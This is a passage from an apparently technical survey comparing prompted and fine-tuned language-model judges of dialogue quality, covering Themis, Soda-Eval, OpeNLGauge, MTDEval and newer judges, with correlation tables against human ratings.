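Suppose GPT-4 rates a reply's coherence ten times, giving it a 2 seven times, a 3 twice and a 5 once. The consistent rating is 2, with a self-consistency of 0.7. If people gave the reply an average of 1.3 on a scale of 1 to 3, that converts to 1.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, which is close to GPT-4's rating, so the item is a good candidate. If their average was 2.7, it converts to 4.4, and the item will probably be dropped.

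Self-consistency measures only how stable GPT-4's ratings are. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* warns that stable scores from an open judge do not show that it agrees with people, and the same applies to GPT-4 as a source of labels. The human ratings are therefore the only outside check on those labels.

Human scores influence Themis less than they may seem to, though, because it learns to reproduce GPT-4's analysis and rating, not the human score. If GPT-4 consistently gives low ratings to short replies that people like, the second filter removes many of them, but Themis is not trained to rate such replies higher. The filter also tends to remove difficult replies, because people and GPT-4 are more likely to disagree on them.

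To keep the data varied, the researchers sampled about 100 items for each combination of task, criterion and rating, and reworded some of the definitions. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the resulting 67,180 items.

### Preference training with a margin

The researchers also used the ten evaluations per item for a second stage of training. They made 10,000 pairs of evaluations of the same item. In each pair, the chosen evaluation has the consistent rating and the rejected one has a different rating. In the coherence example, an evaluation that ends in 2 could be chosen and the one that ends in 5 rejected.

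They adapted a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected one. Let c be the chosen evaluation and r the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, given the prompt, and π₀ the probability that it assigned before this stage. Then

d = β log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β log[π(r)/π₀(r)]

measures how far the model has shifted towards the chosen evaluation, and β controls how far it may move from its starting point. Ordinary DPO minimizes −log σ(d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so the loss shrinks as d grows. Themis's version subtracts a margin:

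loss = −log σ(d − α|R(c) − R(r)|)

R is the rating in each evaluation, and the researchers set α to 1. Suppose d is 1 for two pairs, and the chosen rating is 2 in both:

| Rejected rating | Gap | Ordinary loss | Loss with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 |

If a reply deserves a 2, ordinary DPO treats giving it a 3 and giving it a 5 as equal mistakes. With the margin, the model has to favor the 2 over the 5 much more strongly before the loss becomes small. This suits scoring, because giving the reply a 5 is the worse mistake.

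### Which parts of Themis's training helped

Hu and colleagues tested other versions of Themis on six datasets, one of them for dialogue. The figures are average Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Judge | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| Themis, complete | 0.542 |
| With ordinary DPO | 0.528 |
| Without preference training | 0.508 |
| Trained on all the unfiltered data | 0.493 |
| Trained on 67,000 unfiltered items | 0.476 |
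| Llama-2-13B as the base model | 0.500 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.521 |

Preference training added 0.034, of which the margin accounts for 0.014. Training on the 67,000 selected items gave better results than training on the whole collection. The gain from selection was 0.066 if the models trained on unfiltered data also had preference training and 0.032 if they did not, but the paper does not make clear which is the case. It has no separate ablation for dialogue.

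Themis's lead over GPT-4 looks larger in Kendall correlation (0.486 against 0.417). Ties probably explain part of the difference, because Themis gave each item a single whole-number rating, while the GPT-4 judge averaged repeated ratings, as Chiang and Lee did.

The researchers kept the Topical-Chat ratings out of the training data, and Themis's average rank correlation with them was 0.725, close to GPT-4's 0.746. However, their collection also contains Mehri and Eskenazi's PersonaChat ratings, which use the same six questions, and the paper does not list these among the exclusions. The Topical-Chat result therefore shows that Themis can score new replies, but perhaps not that it can handle a new rating question. Its results on two tasks missing from its training, scoring long answers to questions and scoring how well responses follow instructions, are better evidence of that. Over ten criteria,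 Themis's average correlation with people was 0.545, compared with 0.442 for GPT-4.

### The faults in newer chatbot replies

Nearly all the human ratings available for training a dialogue judge are of older chatbots. Mendonça and colleagues suspected that those chatbots made different mistakes from newer ones, so they used SODA, a collection of 1.5 million everyday conversations in which GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. GPT-3.5 is now an old model too, but far more fluent than the model that wrote the Topical-Chat replies.

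They examined 100 SODA conversations by hand and compared the faults with those that another group had found in four chatbots from before 2022:

| Fault | SODA | Older chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Coherence | 14% | 15% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |
| Fluency | 0% | 1% |
| Other, such as engagement or empathy | 6% | 13% |

They found only one small typo and one irrelevant reply, so a judge good at detecting broken grammar or changes of subject would have found almost nothing. The coherence faults were mostly contradictions, and speakers contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted each other. In one conversation, a speaker who is moving abroad says that the two of them will still be close together.

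Coherence has a narrower meaning here than in the Topical-Chat ratings. It covers replies that contradict or ignore earlier information. The Topical-Chat raters decided whether a reply was a valid continuation, so they would also have marked down an irrelevant one. A judge can often recognize an irrelevant reply from the last message alone, but it may need to connect statements several turns apart to find a contradiction. A judge that agrees closely with the Topical-Chat coherence ratings may therefore still miss contradictions.

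### GPT-4's labels and the human checks

To build Soda-Eval, the researchers had GPT-4 label 122,648 replies from 10,000 of the longest SODA conversations. For each reply, GPT-4 listed any issues with a short explanation, then gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

The researchers also added categories to their list of issues because GPT-4 kept flagging problems that the original list did not cover, such as unsupported assumptions. SODA's creators had replaced names at random without changing the pronouns, so GPT-4 also flagged pronouns that did not seem to match a speaker's name. The researchers gave these cases a separate category so that users could filter them out.

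GPT-4 found no issue in 75% of the replies. Coherence was the most common issue, at 6.9%, followed by engagement at 6.5%. About 81% of the replies received the top score of 5, so roughly two thirds of all pairs of replies tie at 5. Prometheus's training data did not have this imbalance.

People checked the labels in two ways. To check the issue labels, three annotators reviewed each of 200 replies and on average judged 86% of GPT-4's labels correct. They did not agree very closely with one another (average Cohen's kappa was 0.36). By majority vote, GPT-4's label was correct for 92% of the replies it marked as free of issues, 77% of those it marked as having a coherence issue and 61% of those it marked as having repetition. But the annotators were told to check only issues that the researchers classed as objective. These did not include engagement, so nobody checked the engagement labels,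 which made up almost a quarter of the sample.

Five annotators gave overall scores to another 100 replies before seeing anything from GPT-4. GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the annotators' average score, about the same as the individual annotators' mean correlation of 0.75. Each annotator's own ratings were apparently included in the average score, which makes the 0.75 higher.

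The annotators then read GPT-4's list of issues and could change their scores. GPT-4's correlation with their scores rose to 0.82, and most changes were downward. The annotators may have noticed contradictions they had missed, or they may have deferred to GPT-4. The first correlation is the fairer measure because it comes from independent ratings.

### Large gains against GPT-4, small gains against people

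Mendonça and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on about 86,000 of the labelled replies. Each model learned to write a short explanation and give an overall score, but not to give separate scores for criteria such as coherence. A developer can still count the issues that the explanations mention.

They tested the models on held-back Soda-Eval replies, where the correct score is GPT-4's, and on two older sets with human ratings of overall quality. FED consists of Mehri and Eskenazi's ratings of the Meena and Mitsuku conversations, and DSTC10 contains ratings of Topical-Chat replies from a 2021 competition. The table has Spearman correlations before and after fine-tuning:

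| Model | Soda-Eval (GPT-4's scores) | FED (people) | DSTC10 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.297 → 0.594 | 0.449 → 0.491 | 0.331 → 0.355 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.228 → 0.487 | 0.319 → 0.376 | 0.208 → 0.273 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.305 → 0.524 | 0.504 → 0.450 | 0.308 → 0.348 |

Fine-tuning doubled Phi-3-mini's agreement with GPT-4 but raised the model's agreement with people by only 0.04 on FED and 0.02 on DSTC10. Phi-3-mini has about 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning made the larger Llama-3-8B worse on FED. The original Llama-3-8B agreed with people on FED more than the fine-tuned Phi-3-mini did, so a developer who looked only at the first column would have chosen the wrong model for that dataset.

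The researchers attribute the small changes partly to the age of the replies and partly to rating instructions that focused on fluency and simple relevance. That is plausible, since training to find contradictions helps little when the main fault is irrelevance. But the paper does not report how well the fine-tuned models' scores correlate with people's ratings of newer replies.

Multiplying Phi-3-mini's correlation with GPT-4 (0.59) by GPT-4's correlation with the annotators (0.73) gives a rough estimate of 0.43 for Phi-3-mini's correlation with the annotators. This assumes that Phi-3-mini's departures from GPT-4 are unrelated to people's ratings. The actual correlation could be higher if training smoothed out some of GPT-4's random errors, but the training labels gave Phi-3-mini no way to correct errors that GPT-4 makes consistently.

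### Learning GPT-4's preferences on engagement

Engagement is where this limit is easiest to see. The researchers read the models' explanations for the 200 replies that people had checked, and counted an explanation as valid if it was fluent and mentioned all the issues. These are the shares of valid explanations for replies with at least one issue:

| Judge | Counting engagement | Without engagement |
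|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, untuned | 27% | 62% |
| Phi-3-mini, fine-tuned | 49% | 77% |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 29% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 40% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 68% |

GPT-4 alone decided which replies had engagement issues, so the first column shows how often each model flagged the same replies as GPT-4. The small models' low scores there don't establish that they are bad at judging engagement, because people might not have flagged those replies. Among the models without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo came closest to GPT-4. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that this is because it belongs to the same family and probably had similar training data.

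Most of the engagement issues were unhelpful or unspecific replies such as "ok" or "sure". The researchers acknowledge that people might find some of them acceptable, and that models like GPT-4 tend to prefer helpful, wordy replies. If a friend writes that he will bring the tickets, "Sure, see you at six" is a good answer, but a model trained on thousands of complaints about such replies may still give it a low score.

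Fine-tuning raised Phi-3-mini's share of valid explanations by 22 percentage points when engagement was included and by 15 when it was excluded. The 15-point gain is good evidence of skill, because people had checked the non-engagement labels. The additional gain with engagement shows that Phi-3-mini had become better at predicting GPT-4's preferences.

Comparing a judge with the Topical-Chat ratings would not reveal this problem. Those raters were instructed to give simple agreement the lowest mark for engagingness, so a judge that marks down short replies, as GPT-4 does, would agree well with them. A developer whose users like brief answers needs ratings from people who share that preference.

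### Learning from several models

Newer projects have tried to reduce the dependence on one model. The small version of *OpeNLGauge*, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on the outputs of five open-weight models, without human ratings or labels from GPT-4. The five models marked the faulty parts of each text, explained the faults and gave a score, and their average score became the training label. About 10,000 of the 38,000 training examples are dialogue replies, and the nine dialogue criteria include fluency, which the Topical-Chat ratings do not cover.

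On Topical-Chat, this training raised correlations with people's ratings by almost 0.25 over the untuned base model. The improvement was also large for groundedness, which was not among the training criteria. There, the trained model had a higher Pearson correlation than every other fine-tuned language model in the comparison except Themis. However, five experts who checked its explanations on reports of basketball games found only 39% completely correct.

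For conversations as a whole, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, trained a judge called MTDEval on the preferences of five large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The five compared about 11,000 pairs of conversations on ten criteria and overall. MTDEval assigns a score f to each conversation, and the probability that conversation B is better than A is

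P(B better) = Φ[(f(B) − f(A)) / (√2 σ)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the uncertainty in a conversation's quality. Training also estimates how often each of the five models picks the better conversation. Since there are no human labels, the method gives more weight to a model whose choices match those of the other models and MTDEval's own scores. This reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but if all five tend to pick conversations with long-winded replies, the method will count those choices as accurate.

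Tang and colleagues also collected human judgments for each criterion. Five language-technology researchers compared 300 pairs of everyday conversations, and the majority decided whether one was better or the two were equal. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with the majority. Prometheus 2 was given no reference answers.

| Criterion | MTDEval | GPT-4o | Prometheus 2 7B |
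|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72 | 86 | 68 |
| Logicality | 68 | 80 | 74 |
| Conversationality | 79 | 59 | 70 |
| Relevance | 68 | 86 | 82 |
| Personalization | 76 | 63 | 64 |
| Creativity | 75 | 68 | 49 |
| Interactivity | 52 | 59 | 59 |
| Emotionality | 66 | 54 | 66 |
| Informativeness | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Safety | 98 | 92 | 70 |
| Average | 73 | 71 | 67 |

With 300 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to about six points, so MTDEval and GPT-4o are effectively level on average. MTDEval did much better than GPT-4o on conversationality (fluent and natural language) but much worse on relevance and logicality, which together come closest to coherence. Its weakest criterion was interactivity, which includes encouraging the user to continue, and none of the 12 judges exceeded 62% on it. Those low scores may reflect disagreement among the researchers as much as poor judging, but the paper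 reports the researchers' agreement only for overall quality.

A judge's accuracy also depends on how often it declares a tie. Most pairs were probably tied on safety, so a judge that nearly always picks a winner would do badly there. This may be why untuned Llama-3-8B agreed with people on 75% of pairs for personalization but only 18% for safety.

The judge performed better when it learned from all five models than from any one of them. Removing DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers considered the most reliable, lowered correlations with human scores by less than 0.02. The judge takes 0.10 seconds per conversation, compared with 1.36 for Prometheus 2 on the same hardware, because it produces only a number, without an explanation of why a conversation scored badly.

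### Choosing between human and machine labels

Mendonça and colleagues paid about one cent per reply for GPT-4's labels and estimated that human labels would cost 30 cents. Labelling all of Soda-Eval cost about $1,300 at their rate per conversation, while one human rating per reply would have cost about $37,000. GPT-4 also supplied written explanations, which most sets of human ratings lack.

It is unclear how much human labels add. Themis agrees with people better than earlier fine-tuned judges do, but it also has a newer base model than most of them. Its ablations compare selected data with unselected data, but none removes only the check against human ratings, so the other two filters and the balanced sampling could account for much of the benefit of selection.

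Themis's approach also requires human ratings for every candidate item. Hu and colleagues could use ratings that other researchers had published, but a developer with a new chatbot may have only a few hundred. It makes more sense to use these to test the model that will supply the labels on each criterion before training a judge. If the model agrees with the raters' average about as well as another person would, its labels are probably good enough for that criterion. The developer can then use the same ratings to check whether fine-tuning makes the judge better than its base model, which it did not do for Llama-3-8B on FED.

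Current models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did about contradictions and repetition, where annotators could tell that a label was wrong. Engagement depends more on what the users want. If the test shows that the labelling model disagrees with users about engagement, training the small judge on more of its labels will only reproduce the disagreement, and the money is better spent on human ratings of engagement.

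## Comparing the two kinds of judge, criterion by criterion

Several groups have run prompted and fine-tuned judges on the 360 Topical-Chat replies, so a developer can compare the two kinds before testing either. The most useful results come from Hu and colleagues, who compared Themis with earlier judges. These are the Pearson correlations with the human ratings:

| Judge | Kind | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Naturalness |
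|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | Prompted | 0.594 | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.549 |
| GPT-4, analysis first | Prompted | 0.680 | 0.822 | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| Prometheus 13B | Fine-tuned | 0.451 | 0.495 | 0.437 | 0.355 |
| Auto-J 13B | Fine-tuned | 0.452 | 0.490 | 0.339 | 0.425 |
| Themis 8B | Fine-tuned | 0.639 | 0.790 | 0.778 | 0.727 |
| *Ceiling from rater noise* | | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

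In the second row, GPT-4 wrote a short analysis before each rating, as Chiang and Lee advise. Auto-J is a judge that needs no reference answer. Like Prometheus 13B, it is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-13B. The ceilings are the ones calculated earlier from the disagreement between raters.

### The weakest criterion in each row

No criterion is the weakest for every judge. G-Eval is weakest on groundedness, Prometheus on naturalness, and Themis and the analysing GPT-4 on coherence. A developer who tested only one of these judges would therefore conclude that its weakest criterion is the hardest to judge, when other judges may do worse on a different one.

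Some of these gaps are too small to rely on. G-Eval's correlation is only 0.018 lower for groundedness than for naturalness, and replies from 60 contexts are too few to establish a difference that small. The coherence result is more reliable, because the correlations for GPT-4 and Themis are both about 0.09 lower for coherence than for their next weakest criterion. Each judge's weakest criterion also stays the same under Spearman correlation.

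Engagingness is the strongest criterion in all five rows, but for GPT-4 and Themis it leads groundedness by only 0.012. In Spearman correlation, GPT-4 does slightly better on groundedness (0.786) than on engagingness (0.779). Other judges in the same results are strongest on different criteria: UniEval on coherence, X-Eval on groundedness, and TIGERScore, a fine-tuned judge that marks the errors in a text, on naturalness. TIGERScore reaches only 0.137 on groundedness, perhaps because a reply that ignores the supplied fact may contain no error to mark.

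Auto-J does not score criteria separately, so for its row Hu and colleagues compared its one overall score with each set of ratings. This makes it a useful baseline for Prometheus, which can score each criterion with its own rubric and also had a reference answer. The two judges are within 0.005 of each other on coherence and engagingness. Prometheus did better on groundedness, by about 0.10, and worse on naturalness, by 0.07. Its rubrics and reference answers therefore gave it very little advantage over a single general score.

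Themis's scores on the four criteria may also reflect general quality more than they appear to. In *The Oracle Has Spoken*, its naturalness scores for dialogue from the Pythia models correlated at 0.92 with its coherence scores and 0.86 with its engagingness scores. Hu and colleagues tested for the same weakness on summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. They damaged one quality of a text, such as fluency, and measured how far the ratings of the undamaged qualities fell. The average fall was 0.79 points for Themis, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 1.27 for Prometheus. Themis separated the criteria best, but 0.79 points is still a large error on a five-point scale.

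### Three possible explanations

Rater noise does not explain the pattern. GPT-4 reaches 76% of the ceiling on coherence, 92% on engagingness, 86% on groundedness and 89% on naturalness, while Prometheus reaches 51%, 55%, 47% and 41%. Measured against this ceiling, every judge has the same strongest and weakest criterion as before. The main change is that GPT-4 and Themis now do better on naturalness than on groundedness.

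The strict definition of engagingness, which rewards stating an interesting fact, is a more convincing explanation for the agreement in that column. A judge can apply that rule without knowing what anyone enjoys reading. Reply length may also contribute, since the length-sensitive score by Deng and colleagues, at 0.52, agreed with these ratings better than Prometheus or Auto-J did. Those two judges may agree with people best on engagingness only because longer replies got better marks. The agreement of GPT-4 and Themis was well above what length explains.

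The third possibility is the wide gap in quality between the human replies and those of a weak model from 2020. The understandability ratings, which are not in the table, allow a rough estimate of its effect. Raters found about 97% of the human replies understandable and about 54% of the model's. A third of the replies are human, and the average rating has a standard deviation of about 0.38, estimated from these percentages and the raters' agreement. A judge that knew only whether a person or the model had written a reply would then have a correlation with the ratings of

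r = 0.43 × √(1/3 × 2/3) / 0.38 ≈ 0.53

This is higher than any figure in the table for Prometheus or Auto-J. The gap may be narrower on the other criteria, but correlations between 0.4 and 0.5 on this dataset are weak evidence that a judge's scores measure the intended criterion.

The quality gap raises the figures in all four columns, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4 and Themis are weakest on coherence unless the gap is narrower there. It may be narrower, since a clumsy reply can still continue the conversation. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) had a similar result on very different dialogues, conversations with coding agents. The judge's agreement with people (weighted kappa) was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.

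Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval did as well with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4 on Topical-Chat, with average correlations of 0.574 and 0.575. Later results cast doubt on their conclusion that the dataset was relatively easy. When both models analysed before scoring, GPT-4 reached 0.770 and GPT-3.5 only 0.592, so a better judge could still do much better on this dataset.

### Why the comparison is uneven

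Prometheus was the only one of the five judges given reference answers, and they may have helped it more than they would in practice. BLEU, which also uses references, has an average correlation of 0.356 in Hu and colleagues' results but 0.189 in Liu and colleagues'. The first figure may be higher because the original human reply was both the reference and one of the replies to score. That reply would match itself perfectly, and raters usually liked it. Even with this possible advantage, Prometheus was well behind Themis on every criterion.

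The two GPT-4 rows come from different experiments. Hu and colleagues copied the G-Eval figures from Liu and colleagues' paper and ran the analysing GPT-4 themselves about a year later, after OpenAI had updated the model. They may also have calculated the correlations differently. The rows differ most on groundedness, by 0.28, and Chiang and Lee's pooled and within-context results also differed most on that criterion. Some of GPT-4's apparent improvement on groundedness could therefore come from the method of calculation.

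For Themis, possible training on the PersonaChat ratings was an advantage, and giving each reply only one rating was a disadvantage.

Copying figures between papers also spreads mistakes. Hu and colleagues list the 0.577 that Zhong and colleagues originally reported for UniEval, and the figures by criterion in *DecompEval* (2023) agree with it. *OpeNLGauge* repeats the 0.417 from Liu and colleagues' table, which is probably a mislabelled Kendall figure. It also puts UniEval's results for three of the four criteria under the wrong headings. Anyone using these tables to choose a judge should trace each row to its original experiment.

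### What matters more than the kind of judge

The best prompted judge averaged 0.770 over the four criteria, and the best fine-tuned judge averaged 0.733. Judges of the same kind differ much more. The two prompted GPT-4 judges are 0.195 apart, and among the fine-tuned judges, Themis is about 0.3 ahead of both Prometheus and Auto-J. Whether a judge is fine-tuned therefore does little to predict how well it will agree with people.

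Much of the difference between fine-tuned judges comes from their training. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-13B, the model behind Auto-J, on Themis's data. Over six datasets of different kinds of text, the resulting judge had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.500, compared with 0.246 for Auto-J. The two base models were the same size and from the same family, so the data and training method must account for most of the gap.

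Themis's strengths and weaknesses also come largely from GPT-4, which wrote the ratings it was trained on. Its correlations are 0.03 to 0.04 below those of the analysing GPT-4 on all four criteria. Fine-tuning produced a cheap and fairly faithful copy of the prompted judge, with the same weakness on coherence.

For prompted judges, the effect of the format is less certain. With GPT-3.5, asking for an analysis first was only 0.018 better on average than G-Eval's form, and the two experiments may also have used different versions of that model. *HPSS* (2025) found that asking GPT-4o-mini to reason first made almost no difference on Topical-Chat, although other changes to the prompt did matter. The analysis alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4's lead over G-Eval in the main table.

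*OpeNLGauge* separates the model from the prompt better than the main table does. Its authors, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, gave their five open models the same kind of prompt and reported each model's results alongside those of the small judge trained on their output. The results are again Pearson correlations on Topical-Chat:

| Judge | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
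| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 0.600 | 0.655 | 0.781 | 0.506 |
| Mistral Large 2 123B | 0.541 | 0.645 | 0.658 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.480 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.468 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.465 | 0.549 | 0.332 | 0.489 |
| Command R+ 104B | 0.463 | 0.262 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Average of the five models' scores | 0.622 | 0.675 | 0.704 | 0.599 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 0.225 | 0.415 | 0.374 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.531 | 0.622 | 0.485 | 0.522 |

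Even with the same prompt, the models have different weaknesses. Nemotron is weakest on naturalness, Gemma on groundedness and Command R+ on engagingness. Groundedness varies most across the models, from 0.332 to 0.781. A developer who switches models therefore has to test every criterion again.

Small changes to the prompt can also help one criterion and harm another. When the researchers had the models rate the severity of each error in words instead of numbers, Command R+'s rank correlations for engagingness and groundedness each changed by about 0.09, in opposite directions. The average of the five models changed by less than 0.02 on every criterion, so averaging models is a reasonable protection against a prompt that works badly for one of them.

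The fine-tuned 8B judge did better than Qwen, Gemma and Command R+ on all four criteria, although all three helped to write its training data. It could do this because it learned from the average of five models' scores, which is more accurate than most of the individual models. It did worse than that average by 0.05 to 0.09 on coherence, engagingness and naturalness, but by 0.22 on groundedness, the only criterion missing from its training data. It is worth checking whether a small judge's training data covered the criterion before looking at its average result.

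### Thirty models on older conversations

The largest comparison, by Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, uses twelve older dialogue datasets. The researchers tested 30 general-purpose models as judges without training them to score, and also tested GPT-4 on the human-rated data. The closed models rated five criteria from 1 to 5 in a single prompt, and the researchers averaged five attempts. For the open models, they used the probability of answering "Yes" to a question about each criterion, as UniEval does. Part of the gap between closed and open models may therefore come from the scoring method.

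These are average Pearson correlations with human ratings of single replies, for GPT-4 and three of the best other models:

| Model | Relevance | Interestingness | Understandability | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.704 | 0.538 | 0.558 | 0.342 | 0.677 |
| ChatGPT | 0.576 | 0.446 | 0.424 | 0.408 | 0.542 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.616 | 0.343 | 0.384 | 0.317 | 0.601 |
| Tulu 13B | 0.544 | 0.254 | 0.324 | 0.193 | 0.488 |

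All four models agree with human ratings much more on relevance than on interestingness, and relevance is their strongest criterion (here it includes the coherence ratings from Topical-Chat and PersonaChat). In the main table, GPT-4 had the opposite pattern.

The raters' instructions may explain part of the reversal. The interestingness figures combine Mehri and Eskenazi's ratings from Topical-Chat and PersonaChat with their later FED ratings. For FED, crowd workers judged whether the average person would find a reply interesting, a looser question than whether it presents an interesting fact. If the strict definition made engagingness easy to judge on Topical-Chat, agreement should be lower on FED. However, Zhang and colleagues also used a different prompt and more datasets, so the reversal can't be attributed to the definition alone.

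For whole conversations, GPT-4's correlations were 0.760 for coherence, 0.689 for engagingness, 0.620 for informativeness and 0.534 for diversity. These figures come from only 125 FED conversations, because the other five dialogue-level datasets had no usable human ratings of these criteria.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to supply ratings where human ones were missing. The models' correlations were higher when these ratings were included. For specificity, ChatGPT's correlation was 0.408 with human ratings alone and 0.578 on the complete data, and Tulu's rose from 0.193 to 0.427. The added datasets may have been easier to judge, but Tulu was trained partly on GPT-4's writing, so its ratings may also reflect GPT-4's preferences. The human-only results are the better measure of agreement with people.

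General training also made a large difference among models that had not been trained as judges. Tulu 13B and Vicuna 13B are both versions of LLaMA 13B trained to follow instructions. On the complete data, LLaMA's average correlation for single replies was 0.353, compared with 0.444 for Tulu and 0.296 for Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues attribute Tulu's advantage to its more varied training data.

They also found that the average of a model's scores for the four criteria usually agreed with people's overall ratings better than the model's own overall score did. For Chimera 13B, another open model, averaging raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.476. ChatGPT's rose only from 0.542 to 0.564, and PaLM 2's hardly changed. Averaging requires no extra scoring if the developer is already collecting the criterion scores.

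A judge whose scores correlated well with human ratings could still miss particular faults. Zhang and colleagues damaged good replies in several ways and counted how often the relevant score fell by more than a set amount. After they introduced a contradiction, ChatGPT's relevance score fell by more than that amount in only 10% of cases, compared with 53% for PaLM 2 and 52% for Tulu. When they made the reply dull, ChatGPT's interestingness score did so in 11% of cases and PaLM 2's in 43%. No model detected repetition more than 14% of the time.

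The fixed threshold penalizes judges that use only a narrow range of scores, so ChatGPT may have detected more faults than these percentages suggest. But a developer who flags replies below a certain score has the same problem. For that use, a test with deliberately damaged replies can be more informative than another correlation.

### Newer judges on the same ratings

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested much newer models as judges, without reference answers, on replies sampled from Topical-Chat, PersonaChat and FED. The prompted judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The fine-tuned judge was Perplexity's Decider, a version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation.

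The table shows the percentage of ratings on which each judge chose the same level as the rounded human average. It covers the criteria with three levels, which for Topical-Chat and PersonaChat are coherence, engagingness and naturalness. The researchers took the Decider's answer to be either the most probable level or the probability-weighted average of the levels, rounded. The last column compares single raters with the average of the others.

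| Dataset | Decider, most probable | Decider, averaged | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | 60.6 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| PersonaChat | 57.8 | 48.9 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 57.8 | 72.6 |
| FED, single replies | 50.1 | 48.0 | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 63.8 |
| FED, conversations | 41.1 | 37.8 | 46.7 | 56.9 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

With averaging, the Decider was the most accurate judge in the table on Topical-Chat and the least accurate on PersonaChat, although Mehri and Eskenazi had used the same questions for both datasets. Averaging raised the Decider's accuracy by about nine points on Topical-Chat and lowered it by about nine on PersonaChat. A developer who had tested averaging only on Topical-Chat would have chosen the wrong setting for PersonaChat. The samples are small, with 72 replies for Topical-Chat and 60 for PersonaChat, each from 12 contexts,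 but both changes were statistically significant.

When the researchers took the most probable level as the score, the Decider did not differ significantly in accuracy from any of the prompted judges on Topical-Chat or PersonaChat. All three prompted judges were significantly more accurate on single replies from FED, but they cost between 32 and 357 times as much as the Decider over the study's nine datasets, four of which were dialogue. The fine-tuned Decider is therefore better value for conversations like those in Topical-Chat, while the extra cost of a prompted judge may be justified for conversations like those in FED.

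Accuracy also shows that all three prompted judges gave lower scores on average than people did on PersonaChat and FED, which correlations don't show. The same was true of the Decider when its most probable level was taken as its score. With these lower scores, as with Prometheus's, too many replies would fall below a fixed threshold.

Combining the two kinds of judge has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. On Topical-Chat, judges agreed more with each other (average weighted kappa 0.64) than with people (0.52). On single replies from FED, the figures were 0.55 and 0.38. The median verdict of several judges was never significantly more accurate than the best judge in the group. More reasoning effort and more expensive models from the same companies did not change the overall result.

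Part of the similarity may come from training. An OpenAI model related to Luna labelled some of the Decider's training data, much as GPT-4 labelled Themis's. But the researchers found similar shared errors with another judge, Jev, whose training data is not public, so they could not tell whether training was the cause. Whatever the cause, agreement between a prompted and a fine-tuned judge is poor evidence that both are right.

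### Fluency

Fluency is missing from the main table because the Topical-Chat raters did not score it. Hu and colleagues report fluency results for the same five judges on news summaries. Themis had the highest rank correlation with people's ratings, at 0.571, followed by GPT-4 at 0.480, G-Eval at 0.455, Prometheus at 0.189 and Auto-J at 0.154. Fluency was G-Eval's weakest criterion on summaries and Prometheus's strongest, but G-Eval still agreed with people much more closely on it.

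These results may not carry over to conversation. Summaries of news articles are mostly complete sentences of edited prose, while a good chat reply can be a fragment such as "Lucky you!" In Tang and colleagues' comparison of everyday conversations, Prometheus 2 did better than GPT-4o on fluent and natural language, so the order of the judges can reverse. The FED ratings are a better starting point for a chat judge because they cover the fluency of 375 single replies.

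## Testing judges on dialogues from current models

Most of the ratings in these comparisons are for replies from older chatbots. The Soda-Eval count showed that newer chatbots have different faults, so a judge's good agreement with people on old replies is weak evidence that it will agree well with them on new ones.

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups collected human ratings of newer dialogues and compared them with judges' scores. Many of the chatbots are small open models rather than the strongest available, but nearly all write fluently, which makes their dialogues harder to judge.

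### Human and machine replies in role-play

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) uses the six Topical-Chat questions with their original scales. The dialogue is a training exercise in which the user negotiates a software contract with a simulated supplier. Each of the 23 turns has two possible supplier replies, one scripted by a person and one generated by a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Thirty-eight people each rated about half of the turns, so each of the 46 replies has 19 ratings.

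The best judge of overall quality was Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are its Pearson correlations with the human ratings, first without examples and then with six rated examples in the prompt:

| Criterion | All replies | Human-written | Machine-written | All, with examples | Machine-written, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Coherence | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
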